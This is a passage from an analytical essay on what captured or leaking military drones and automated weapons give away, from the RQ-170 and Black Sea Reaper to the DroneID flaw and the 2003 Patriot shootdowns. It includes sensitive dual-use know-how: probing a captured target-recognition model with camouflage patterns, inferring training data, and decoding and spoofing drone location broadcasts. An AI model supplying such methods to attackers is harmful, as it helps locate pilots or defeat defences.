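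Ynet estimates that Iran has built only about 50 of the most advanced version, the Shahed-191, since 2017, and has rarely used any of its copies in combat. Iran therefore seems to have gained a useful shape and a source of ideas, but not a drone equal to the original. Erasing all the data on the captured drone would not have prevented this, because anyone who looked at the wreck could see the shape. The copies also led the US Army to add the Sentinel to its manual on recognising aircraft by sight in May 2017, C4ISRNET reports, since troops might one day see that outline on an enemy drone.

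### The Black Sea, March 2023: erase, then crash

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. They flew in front of it and dumped fuel on it, and one of them struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The Russian defence ministry denied hitting it. Task & Purpose reported a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the US military decided to crash the drone into the sea because the collision had made it uncontrollable.

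"Uncontrollable" most likely meant that the crew could no longer keep the Reaper in the air but could still send it commands. Washington Examiner's *US drone hit by Russian pilot ‘sank to an unrecoverable depth’* (2023) describes how the video from the drone's camera cut out for 60 seconds at the collision and then returned, showing a damaged propeller, so the drone was still transmitting. European Security & Defence's *Tensions raised in Black Sea region after downing of US MQ-9* (2023) relays a CNN report in which two US officials said that the operators had remotely wiped the drone's sensitive software during the descent. If the officials were right, the drone was also still receiving commands.

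The usual risk of erasing a drone is that the crew may lose control of it, but this one was going to crash anyway, so the decision to erase was unusually easy. Operators in the RQ-170 case could not erase their drone because they had lost the link before anyone knew there was something to erase.

It is less clear what they erased. CNN's officials mentioned sensitive software. An Air Force spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the crew had secured and wiped "all sensitive data" before the crash. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioned only "mitigating measures", after which "whatever was of value is no longer of value", according to Rev's *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing* (2023). In these statements, none of them listed what was erased or explained how the crew checked that the command had worked. Their accounts support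 the claim that the crew erased something, but the claim that the erasure was complete relies on the Air Force's word.

The sea also gave some protection. Milley put the depth at 4,000 or 5,000 feet and thought the drone had probably broken up. But the Americans had trouble reaching the wreck too. The Maritime Executive's *Russia attempts to salvage downed American drone in Black Sea* explains that the US Navy had no surface ships in the Black Sea and that the Bosporus was closed to warships. The Russian navy was close by, and a senior Russian official said on television that it would try to recover the wreck. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, at first said the US Navy would try as well. A week later the Air Force spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that there was no recovery effort and that the drone lay too deep to reach.

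Russia probably collected some floating pieces. About eight hours after the crash, radio hobbyists began recording Russian ship and aircraft crews discussing debris they had recovered, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Daily Wire's *Russia Has Recovered Pieces Of Downed U.S. Drone*. *Russia reportedly recovers some debris from US drone in the Black Sea*, an unsigned summary of the same report, lists parts of the engine casing, nose, wing and fuel tank, with no sign of sensitive technology. The Pentagon said it could not confirm that Russia had picked up anything.

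The claim that Russia raised the main wreck is much weaker. It comes from ForPost, a Sevastopol news site, which cited one unnamed source close to the Russian defence ministry. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) relays ForPost as reporting that Russia had retrieved debris from a depth of 900 metres. But in Meduza's *A Russian military underwater robot reportedly finds downed U.S. drone* (2023), ForPost's source says only that an underwater robot had found the wreck, and that lifting it would take methods like those used for a sunken submarine. The location is also doubtful, because the source put the wreck about 60 kilometres from Sevastopol at 900 metres, while the Americans put it about 120 kilometres from Crimea and at least 1,200 metres down. Russia may have found the wreck, but no good public evidence shows that it raised the sensors or computers.

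### Ukraine, October 2024: a shot that left the wreck with the enemy

The S-70 Okhotnik is a Russian combat drone with the flying-wing shape of the RQ-170 but several times its weight. On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region, filmed one aircraft firing a missile at another. The target fell behind Ukrainian lines, and photographs of the wreck soon showed that it was an Okhotnik.

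Most analysts concluded that the Russians had lost control of the drone and that an escorting fighter, probably a Su-57, had shot it down to keep it from the Ukrainians. This is reasonable, since Russia had tested the two types together since 2019 and the drone was flying deeper into Ukrainian territory when the missile hit it. But the footage shows only the shot and the wreck, and Russia gave no public explanation at the time, so the loss of control and its cause are both inferences. Ukrainian jamming could have cut the link, or the drone could have broken down. The fighter pilot could also have shot it down by mistake, though that is less likely with an aircraft so large and rare.

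If the Russians did mean to protect their secrets, the shot worked only partly. The wreck burned, but a missile that brings down an aircraft this size still leaves tonnes of it on the ground. Ukrainian military intelligence later published a list of foreign-made electronic parts from the drone, including chips from American and European companies. Ukraine and its allies learned something from those parts about Russia's supply chain and gaps in the sanctions. Ukrainian accounts also described the remains of a glide bomb, which suggests that the Russians were using the Okhotnik in combat rather than just testing it. Ukraine has not made public what it learned from the structure, coating and computers, and it would have good reasons to keep that quiet.

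Shooting earlier might have dropped the drone on Russian-held ground. The waiting rule from the 2009 case applies here, with the front line as the border. Once the drone had crossed it, the fighter could no longer keep the wreck out of Ukrainian hands and could only make sure that it was in pieces. That may still have been worth a missile, because a drone that continued on autopilot and came down gently could have given Ukraine a largely intact aircraft, like the one Iran got in 2011.

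| Case | State of the link | Options | Decision | What the opponent obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Lost on 29 November and never restored | Recover it, blow it up, bomb it, leave it | Leave it and ask for it back | A nearly whole aircraft and its shape; how much data is disputed |
| MQ-9, Black Sea, 2023 | Apparently working in both directions, except for a 60-second gap in the video | Erase it, crash it in deep water, try to recover it | Erase and crash; no recovery effort | Probably some floating pieces; recovery from the seabed unconfirmed |
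| S-70, Ukraine, 2024 | Probably lost, but unconfirmed | Keep trying to regain control, let it fly on, shoot it down | Shoot it down, over Ukrainian-held ground | A burnt wreck, foreign-made electronics, remains of a bomb |

### Encryption and key deletion

Encryption scrambles the stored data so only someone with the right key can read it. A modern key is usually 256 random bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, so no captor will find it by trying them all. Captors instead look for the key, or for a mistake in how the designers used it.

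A working drone needs its own key to encrypt the video it records and to decrypt the maps and software it stores. If the key sits in ordinary permanent memory next to the data, encryption offers little protection. Designers can instead keep the key only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes. This works well if the drone crashes and its battery fails, but less well if it lands softly with the power on, as the RQ-170 may have done. Designers can also give the drone a key that can only encrypt, and keep the key for reading the recordings at the base. This protects recordings very well but not software and maps, which the drone has to read for itself.

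Deleting the key is the fastest way to make encrypted data useless. If a drone carried one terabyte of recordings and its storage could write 500 megabytes a second, overwriting everything would take about 33 minutes, which may be longer than the aircraft takes to fall. Overwriting a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a second. "Wiping" a drone during its descent therefore probably means deleting keys and a few selected files, although the Air Force has not said what the crew of the Black Sea Reaper did.

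The method fails if the drone holds another copy of the key or any unencrypted data. It also cannot take back anything the drone has already broadcast.

The commander can have every other unit stop accepting the lost drone's keys and switch to new ones, which requires no contact with the drone. This protects future messages even if the enemy reads the old key off the wreck. But the new keys have to reach every unit, and any unit that misses the change drops out of the network during a battle. If each drone has its own key, the commander only has to cancel one, but if the whole force shares a key, losing one cheap drone may mean changing the key on thousands of others.

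### Tamper protection and remote erasure

Tamper protection is meant to delete the keys when a captor starts work on the drone. The keys sit in a sealed chip or module that erases itself when its sensors detect somebody opening the case or changing the voltage or temperature. Some modules need a small battery to keep the sensors running after the main power fails, and once it runs out, only their physical construction protects the keys.

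The sensors also have to tolerate military conditions, because a hard landing or a very cold night can look like tampering. If they are too sensitive, the unit's own mechanics will keep erasing the drones' data during repairs, and someone will eventually switch the protection off. If they are not sensitive enough, a laboratory with enough time may get in without triggering them.

Each captured drone also gives the captor another chance to extract keys, and more practice. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of defeating the protection on any one drone, and each failed attempt destroys that drone's keys. If the laboratory has one drone, the keys are probably safe. If it has ten, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and higher if the laboratory learns from its failures. Tamper protection is therefore worth more on a rare aircraft such as the RQ-170 than on a cheap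 drone that an army loses by the hundred every week, unless each cheap drone has keys that work on nothing else.

Remote erasure lets a person decide, which avoids many of these false triggers. It worked in the Black Sea, by the official account, because the crew still had a link to the drone after its propeller was damaged. The crew may also receive an acknowledgement that the secrets have been erased. Without one, the commander should assume they are still on the drone. Like a kill switch, the erase command needs strong protection against enemy use.

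An onboard trigger works even when the link is dead. The simplest is a timer that deletes the keys unless the drone receives a signal from its operator. With a five-minute timer, five minutes of jamming would erase the keys of every drone in the area. A timer of several hours would prevent this, but a captor could reach the drone and cut its power before the keys were deleted.

A better design uses several conditions, for example a lost link combined with a landing outside the planned area. In the Iranian engineer's account, however, the RQ-170's navigation system placed it at its home base when it landed in Iran, so a trigger that relied on GPS would not have detected the wrong location. The malfunction theory raises a similar problem, since the suspected fault was in the data on which the drone's automatic dump depended. The trigger needs information from a source other than the system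 most likely to fail or mislead it.

### When self-destruction pays

A self-destruct charge can destroy hardware that an erase command would leave intact. Government Executive reports that officials had hoped the RQ-170 would destroy itself. The Iranians who first reached it knew it might be rigged to do so, but they "were so excited they could not stay away", the engineer told The Christian Science Monitor.

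Fitting a charge is a bet on every flight, including all the ones on which nothing goes wrong. Let c be the chance that a flight ends in capture, and e the chance that the charge then works. Let S be the value of the secrets it would destroy. Let f be the chance that the charge fires by mistake on a flight, and A the loss if it does, including any people it hurts. Ignoring the weight and price of the charge, fitting it pays when

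ceS > fA.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one flight in 1,000 ends in capture, and that a self-destruct charge works nine times out of ten but fires by mistake once in 10,000 flights. The charge is then worth fitting if the secrets are worth more than about a ninth of the loss from a mistake. If it fires by mistake once in 500 flights, the secrets have to be worth more than twice that loss. The secrets on a camera drone with a few hours of video probably aren't worth that much. Those on a stealth aircraft might be, but a charge strong enough to destroy the wings as well as the computers is heavy and endangers the people who load and repair the drone.

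Reliable self-destruction is possible when the task is simple. US officials claimed in 2004 that the self-destruct system in American landmines had never failed in more than 67,000 tests. Zero failures in that many independent tests would mean, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000. But those mines destroy themselves after a set time, regardless of circumstances. A drone's self-destruct system must distinguish capture by the enemy from a landing in a friendly field with a dead radio, which is harder than making the charge explode reliably.

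A smaller charge that destroys only the storage and the key module is often a better compromise. Others can still copy the airframe, but the charge threatens fewer bystanders and does less damage if it goes off by mistake.

### What a captured AI model gives away

Some newer drones carry a model, a large file of numbers learned from examples, that lets them recognise targets or find their way without a link. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone recovered in Ukraine that used a commercial Nvidia computing module to search for and select targets. An opponent who captures such a drone may get the model along with the electronics.

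A lost drone's software can most directly reveal what the drone looks for. A recognition model sorts what the camera sees into categories, and the list of categories shows which vehicles or weapons the designers cared about. The software around the model may contain the confidence score at which the drone attacks. If the drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, those images may show where its planners expected it to fly.

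A captured model also lets the opponent test new camouflage patterns in a laboratory, instead of waiting for drones to attack and seeing which vehicles they miss. At 30 pictures a second, engineers can run 10,000 patterns through the model in less than six minutes. They can also see how each change to a picture moves the model's score, and use that to choose what to try next. Patterns that fool the model in the laboratory do not always work in the field, where dust, distance and changing light make many of them ineffective.

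An opponent may also recover traces of the training data. A model sometimes gives higher confidence scores to pictures it was trained on than to similar new ones, so an opponent who already has a picture can estimate whether it was in the training set. That might suggest that a spy or a satellite had photographed a particular site. The evidence is statistical and often weak. Rebuilding a recognisable picture from the model alone is harder still, particularly if the training set was very large. The opponent could also reuse the model in its own drones, perhaps after retraining it to attack different vehicles.

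Encrypting the model protects it while the drone is switched off, but the drone has to decrypt it to use it. Remote erasure doesn't help on a drone built to work without a link. The drone also can't delete its model during the attack, because it needs the model until the last second. If the warhead then fails to explode, the enemy may recover the whole system intact.

Replacing a model also takes much longer than replacing a key, because a unit can generate a key in moments but designers have to train and test a model. A new key is unrelated to the old one, whereas many patterns that fooled the old model will also fool a new one trained on much the same pictures. A commander who loses one of these drones therefore has to decide whether to keep flying the others with the same model. Losing one drone is usually a poor reason to ground the rest, but if they suddenly start missing vehicles they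 used to find, the commander should suspect that the enemy has been studying a captured one.

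## A drone that leaks while it works: the intercepted Predator video

The RQ-170 and the Black Sea Reaper put secrets at risk because they came down where an opponent might reach them. A drone can also leak secrets while working normally. By 2009 American forces in Iraq had learned that insurgents were recording video from Predators in flight. Stopping the leak was difficult because American soldiers were relying on the same video.

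### The laptops

In December 2008 US forces captured a Shiite militant in Iraq whose laptop contained Predator video, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. In July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal in December 2009. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) dates the first evidence to July 2009, but that was probably the find that showed how common the practice was. A source told the Journal that the July laptops held "days and days and hours and hours of proof". Officials stepped up efforts to stop the interceptions only after July, about seven months after the first laptop was found.

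The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which a Russian company sold online for $25.95. One of its developers told Gorman and colleagues that it was meant for picking up music, films and other files downloaded by satellite. The drones were sending unencrypted video, so anyone with the right receiver could watch without breaking into anything. US officials found no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone, and the security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Intercepting Predator Video* that the Predator's command channel had always been encrypted.

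Accounts differ on which signal the militants received. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* described a satellite link, which a Predator uses when it is too far from base to transmit directly. Wired magazine's Danger Room blog described direct transmissions from aircraft to troops below. Some officers thought these transmissions were hard to intercept because they were weak and needed a clear line of sight. But in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, noted that a good antenna can make up for a weak signal. He also calculated that a drone at 1,500 metres has a line of sight of nearly 140 kilometres over flat ground, which means someone could be watching from anywhere in an area of about 60,000 square kilometres.

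If a commander switches the video off, the effect depends on which route is leaking. A crew flying by satellite can do without the direct broadcast to the troops, but if the leak is in the satellite feed the crew watches, switching it off means the crew can't see either.

### A weakness the Pentagon had known about since Bosnia

General Atomics, the Predator's maker, designed the system in the early 1990s, when encryption was less common and harder to include. Bellovin suspected that a video encryptor would have added noticeably to the drone's weight and cost, at a time when the United States did not think it faced a major enemy.

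The military then made the problem harder to fix by giving the video to many more people. In 2002 it developed ROVER, a portable receiver that shows soldiers the video from an aircraft overhead. *What Were They Thinking?* (Williams, 2009) quotes an email to Wired that says the early units were "fielded so fast" that the signal went out unencrypted. The military issued thousands of receivers and fitted nearly all its combat aircraft to transmit to them, so the leak affected crewed aircraft as well as drones.

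Officials had known of the flaw since the Bosnia campaign in the 1990s, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Long War Journal (2009). CBS News lists several other warnings. A 1999 presentation at an Air Force school stated that the Predator was designed to work with unencrypted links. In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby came across NATO surveillance video from the Balkans. A 2005 CIA report suggested that Saddam Hussein's government had probably intercepted drone video before the 2003 invasion. This was a guess based on a former minister's account of being shown live overhead pictures of American bases.

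The Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the missing encryption in 2004 and 2005, De Luce reports, citing the Journal. They worried mainly that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed it to American commanders. This would be more dangerous than interception alone, since altered video could send troops to the wrong house. But senior staff dismissed the concern, and officials assumed insurgents lacked the skill to exploit the flaw. By 2009 insurgents no longer needed much skill, because they could buy software to intercept the video for $26.

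### Switch it off, encrypt it or leave it on

Let T be what the video is worth to the troops on a mission, and E the harm done if the enemy watches it too. Let r be the share of T that remains after encryption, when soldiers without a new receiver or the right key can see nothing. An open feed is worth T − E, an encrypted one rT, and no feed at all is worth nothing. Encrypting is better than leaving the feed open when

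E > (1 − r)T.

If only 40% of the soldiers who need the video can decrypt it, encryption makes sense only when the enemy's watching would cancel more than 60% of its value. If the drone has no encryption equipment, the commander can only leave the video on or switch it off, and switching it off is better only if E is greater than T.

The answer can differ between missions. A drone guarding a long road may have to serve any patrol in trouble, including allied ones, so r is low. In a raid on a single house, only one team needs the video, and the commander can give that team the right receivers beforehand. E is also high in a raid, because the whole mission fails if the man inside intercepts the video and recognises his own roof. This reasoning fits a defence official's statement to De Luce that the military routinely encrypted some sensitive feeds, though it was unclear how many.

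Schneier thought that leaving the Predator video open was "almost certainly the right decision", because the enemy gained little from it and encryption would have been a large burden. Militants who came across the video would rarely know what they were looking at or why. Encryption would have meant producing, guarding, transporting and destroying keys for soldiers of several nations in constantly changing conditions. The receivers would become classified equipment, and everyone who used one would need a security clearance. One missing key could leave a unit without video in a firefight. Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks* adds that the video loses its value very quickly.

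He is persuasive about the drawbacks of encryption but less so about the harm from interception. A militant who lives in the area can recognise his own street without a caption. As Gorman and colleagues pointed out, the video could also show insurgents which roads and buildings the Americans were watching, and that knowledge stays useful for longer than any single image.

Schneier also proposed, as a compromise, a lighter, commercial-grade system with keys that soldiers without clearances could carry in their pockets. The National Security Agency, which sets American military encryption standards, had designed its systems to keep out Soviet intelligence. Russia might break the lighter system, but Iraqi militants probably couldn't. In the formula, this raises r without bringing back much of E. However, Bellovin warned that simple key schemes can fail once the enemy gets hold of a single receiver.

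### A five-year repair

The military left the feeds on and began adding encryption. On the day the story broke, a defence official told reporters the problem was "an old issue that's been addressed". But the Air Force did not plan to finish the work until 2014, according to Defense One's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009). A news report copied on the blog Starting Points (2009) adds that the 2014 date did not allow for refitting the existing fleet.

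The repair was slow partly because many parts of the network between the drones and their users needed upgrading as well as the drones, officials told the Journal, and because some of General Atomics' equipment did not work readily with standard encryption. Air Combat Command described tests of small, low-power encryption for both control and video links, which suggests that on some drones the control link needed protection too. By October 2012 the military had encrypted only 30 to 50 percent of the feeds, according to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012). StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) predicted that the large drones would need another two years.

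In 2009, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there were no reports of operational damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Another official told the Journal that the interceptions had harmed no troops and compromised no missions. Mullen's statement is easier to believe because he spoke only of reports, and this kind of harm is very hard to detect. If a militant sees his house on a drone feed and leaves, the Americans find an empty house, as they would if he had left for some other reason. Long War Journal raised the possibility that Pakistani intelligence officers had used the feeds to warn Taliban leaders, but said this was speculation. A better test would have been to compare how often targets escaped when the video was encrypted and when it was open, but the Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

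The same weakness later appeared in Ukraine on much cheaper drones. In 2025 many of the small attack drones on both sides still sent unencrypted analogue video, because the transmitters are light, cheap and fast. Soldiers carry receivers that show them the picture from an approaching drone. The video loses most of its value when the drone explodes a few minutes later, but if the enemy records it from take-off, it can show where the pilot is hiding.

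### Drones that broadcast their pilot's position

Some drones directly reveal the pilot's position. DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's consumer drones, and soldiers in Ukraine use them widely to find targets and correct artillery fire. The drones broadcast a signal called DroneID so that police and airports can trace whoever is flying them. DJI sold AeroScope, a receiver for the signal, and had said that the signal was encrypted.

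Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, showed that it was not. They scanned the radio bands that the drones use and found short bursts, separate from the video, that repeated every 640 milliseconds. They worked out how to read the bursts by studying the signal and taking apart the drone's software. Each burst contained the drone's serial number, position, height and speed, the "home point" it would return to, and the pilot's position, so a single burst was enough to locate both drone and pilot.

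The researchers built a receiver from a laptop and an off-the-shelf radio, and tested it outdoors on several DJI models while both drone and pilot were moving. It decoded about 37% of the bursts, or roughly one every two seconds. Its range was only about ten metres because they built it to understand the signal, not to track drones from afar. DroneXL (2023), citing Wired, wrote that a hacker could find an operator from miles away. That would take a better receiver than the researchers used, but armies can buy or build one. Ukraine's government complained publicly in March 2022 that Russian troops were using AeroScope.

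For a commander, this leak is worse than open video because it endangers a trained person. The drone is cheap and may be kilometres from the pilot, but an artillery crew that knows the pilot's coordinates can fire at once. The pilot has to move, even after switching the drone off, and should not return to the launch site, since the drone's home point may have revealed that location too.

A pilot can also use the leak to mislead the enemy. Schiller and colleagues installed an ordinary app that fakes a phone's location, and the drone broadcast the fake location as the pilot's. One burst they published gives the drone's location as Bochum, in western Germany, and the pilot's as near Saint-Tropez, some 900 kilometres away. The drone's software did not check whether this was plausible. In a war, a pilot would choose somewhere closer and more believable. The commander would have to make sure that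 nobody lived there, because the trick is meant to draw enemy fire. The trick fails against an enemy who can trace the radio signal from the pilot's controller.

The researchers also found a hidden command that seemed to switch the broadcast off, but the drone kept transmitting, with the word "fake" in place of the data. DJI corrected its claim about encryption, but many civil drones have since been legally required to make broadcasts that anyone can read. The European and American standards the researchers describe, which were due to take effect in 2023, require drones to broadcast their position and their pilot's without encryption. An army that buys civil drones in 2026 therefore has to check what they transmit before it flies them.

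### Flying in radio silence

Encryption hides the content of a signal, but an enemy can still detect the signal and, with direction-finding equipment, locate the transmitter. To avoid this, a drone has to stop transmitting or use a cable. Partly for this reason, both armies in Ukraine now fly drones that trail a long optical fibre.

The Evo Tactical, a reconnaissance drone from the Dutch company DeltaQuad, can fly in radio silence. According to *Stealth Switch*, a page of the drone's manual, the operator plans a route in advance and adds commands to turn the radio off at one point and on again at another. Between the two points, the drone flies by itself and transmits nothing. The operator should regain the link a few seconds after the radio comes back on.

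This only works if the drone does not treat a lost link as an emergency. According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the standard reaction is to fly home after 60 seconds. During a planned mission, however, the drone ignores that setting by default and carries on, because DeltaQuad expects the link to be lost on such missions. The manual also mentions that many local laws require drones to return.

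The default helps against jamming too, since an enemy can't send the drone home by blocking its radio. But the commander can't recall the drone, even if friendly gunners ahead have just received orders to shoot at anything that flies. The commander also can't tell planned silence from a crash or a capture until the drone is due to transmit again.

Even then, the wind makes the deadline uncertain. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour covers a silent stretch of 40 kilometres in 40 minutes in still air, but needs 53 minutes against a headwind of 15 kilometres an hour. A commander who cancels its encryption keys after 45 minutes may lock out a drone that is just late, but waiting an hour gives anyone who captured it early most of that hour to work on it.

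Pausing the drone is also risky if the operator has disabled its reaction to a lost link. If the link fails while the drone is circling, it keeps circling until the link returns or the battery runs low. The manual therefore tells operators to check the setting before they pause the drone in flight.

DeltaQuad's claim that the silent drone is undetectable to interception systems applies only to systems that listen for radio signals. Radar can still find it, and people on the ground may see or hear it. The ground station can also give the crew away if it keeps transmitting while the drone is silent. If the drone always turns its radio back on at the same place, the enemy will learn where to listen.

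## Taking an automated weapon out of the fight: Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British jet. Commanders then took the Patriots only partly out of the fight, because Iraq was still firing missiles. Ten days after the first shootdown, Patriots shot down an American jet.

The Patriot is a supervised automated weapon rather than a mobile robot. Soldiers drive its radar and launchers into place and sit at the controls, but in one of its modes it finds, classifies and attacks targets by itself while they watch. Its commanders faced the same decision as those with a failing drone. They had to decide whether to keep using a machine that had proved dangerous, without knowing when it would go wrong again, and excluding it meant losing its protection. No enemy had compromised the Patriot, and its computer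 was applying the criteria it had been given when it misread the British jet.

### How a Patriot battery finds and attacks a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. When the radar picks up an object, the computer classifies it by how it flies and whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The computer then puts a symbol on the crew's screen. If the symbol stands for a ballistic missile, the operator has only seconds to override the machine or let it fire, according to CBS News.

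Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

The Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because shooting down a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. Hawley thinks this experience made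 the Army complacent.

### The Tornado and the F-16

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado.

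The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Like a drone with a burnt-out transmitter, the Tornado was harmless but could not signal that it was. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had no codes for the simpler type that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

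On 24 March another Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf as it prepared to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it. He too had very little time, because a radar lock can mean a missile is coming. A reporter with the battery saw a white flash, and the people around him thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Nobody died.

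Misreadings were probably more common than these incidents suggest. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft had shown up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as writing that many allied pilots considered the Patriot a greater threat than any of Iraq's anti-aircraft missiles.

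### Why commanders did not switch the batteries off

Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The radar and computer stayed in automatic mode, but the battery could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could attack it. This was a partial exclusion, in which the machine keeps running but loses part of its power to act.

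They had good reason not to go further. *patriot hype patriot reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 Iraqi missile launches during the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that nine of the missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, and in 1991 a single Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. In the exclusion threshold, V (the loss from excluding a sound machine) was therefore unusually large.

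The case for some restriction was strong too, because so many friendly aircraft were in the air. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. The Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Even at that low rate, two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, because they engaged only nine real missiles. To bring that share down to 1%, the Patriots could have made no more than one such mistake in about 450,000 flights. Better software alone was unlikely to achieve that in the middle of a war.

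Commanders had narrower options than taking the Patriots out of the fight. They could have stopped the batteries from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles, or at least tightened the criteria to match weapons Iraq was known to have. The British inquiry thought the Army should have tightened the criteria beforehand. Either change might have saved the Tornado with little loss of protection. Neither would have helped the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down later, because they engaged it as a ballistic missile, the kind of threat they were deployed to stop. Commanders could also have moved the aircraft instead of restricting the weapon. The inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriots could fire.

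The command arrangements may have made a clear decision harder. According to the Ministry of Defence, the land commander held operational command of the Army's air-defence units, while the air operations centre had tactical control of all air defence. A missile that got through would most likely kill soldiers or others on the ground, whereas a Patriot fired at a friendly aircraft by mistake would kill aircrew. The two headquarters were therefore likely to weigh the risks differently, although the inquiry does not report any dispute between them.

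Putting the launchers on standby did nothing to reduce the danger that the F-16 incident had exposed. The pilot had reacted to the radar, which has to stay on for the battery to detect anything.

### The second look, 2 April

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, and they killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

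In Hawley's account, however, electromagnetic interference, not the jet, produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile's predicted position, it switched on its own seeker, searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

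A ballistic missile flies several times faster than a jet, so two batteries watching a jet should have noticed its speed. Central Command's summary doesn't explain why they didn't. The version from Hawley, who led the Army's internal efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, does explain it, because the batteries would have been watching a false track instead of the jet. But his version is harder to reconcile with Central Command's statement that both batteries had detected the aircraft, and the two accounts describe different orders. In both accounts, the people in charge acted on a threat that did not exist, and the second look failed to catch the error.

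The order that Hawley describes was so dangerous because of how launcher status and mode combine:

| Launchers | Mode | What has to happen before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Automatic | Nothing more, unless the crew stops it |
| Ready | Semi-automatic | The crew authorises the attack |
| Standby | Automatic | Somebody brings a launcher to ready |
| Standby | Semi-automatic | Somebody brings a launcher to ready, and the crew authorises the attack |

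Commanders had chosen to keep the battery on standby in automatic mode. In that setting, the battery can fire as soon as it is taken off standby. The tactical director acted as if he still had another decision to make, which would have been true only in semi-automatic mode. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the battery was in or forgot under pressure.

Commanders could have added the missing step by switching to semi-automatic mode, but this would have slowed the response. A ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres is in the air for only about three minutes, ignoring air resistance, and in that time the radar has to find it, people have to decide what to do and the interceptor has to reach it. Semi-automatic mode also gives less computer support than crews need to shoot down a ballistic missile. It would have been safer to keep automatic mode and make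 sure everyone knew that "ready" meant "fire".

An Army board later concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight. An interceptor averaging 1.2 kilometres a second covers 20 kilometres in about 17 seconds. In that time somebody would have had to realise that the launch was unintended or the track false, and then order the abort. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

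### Judging in seconds what the machine had judged

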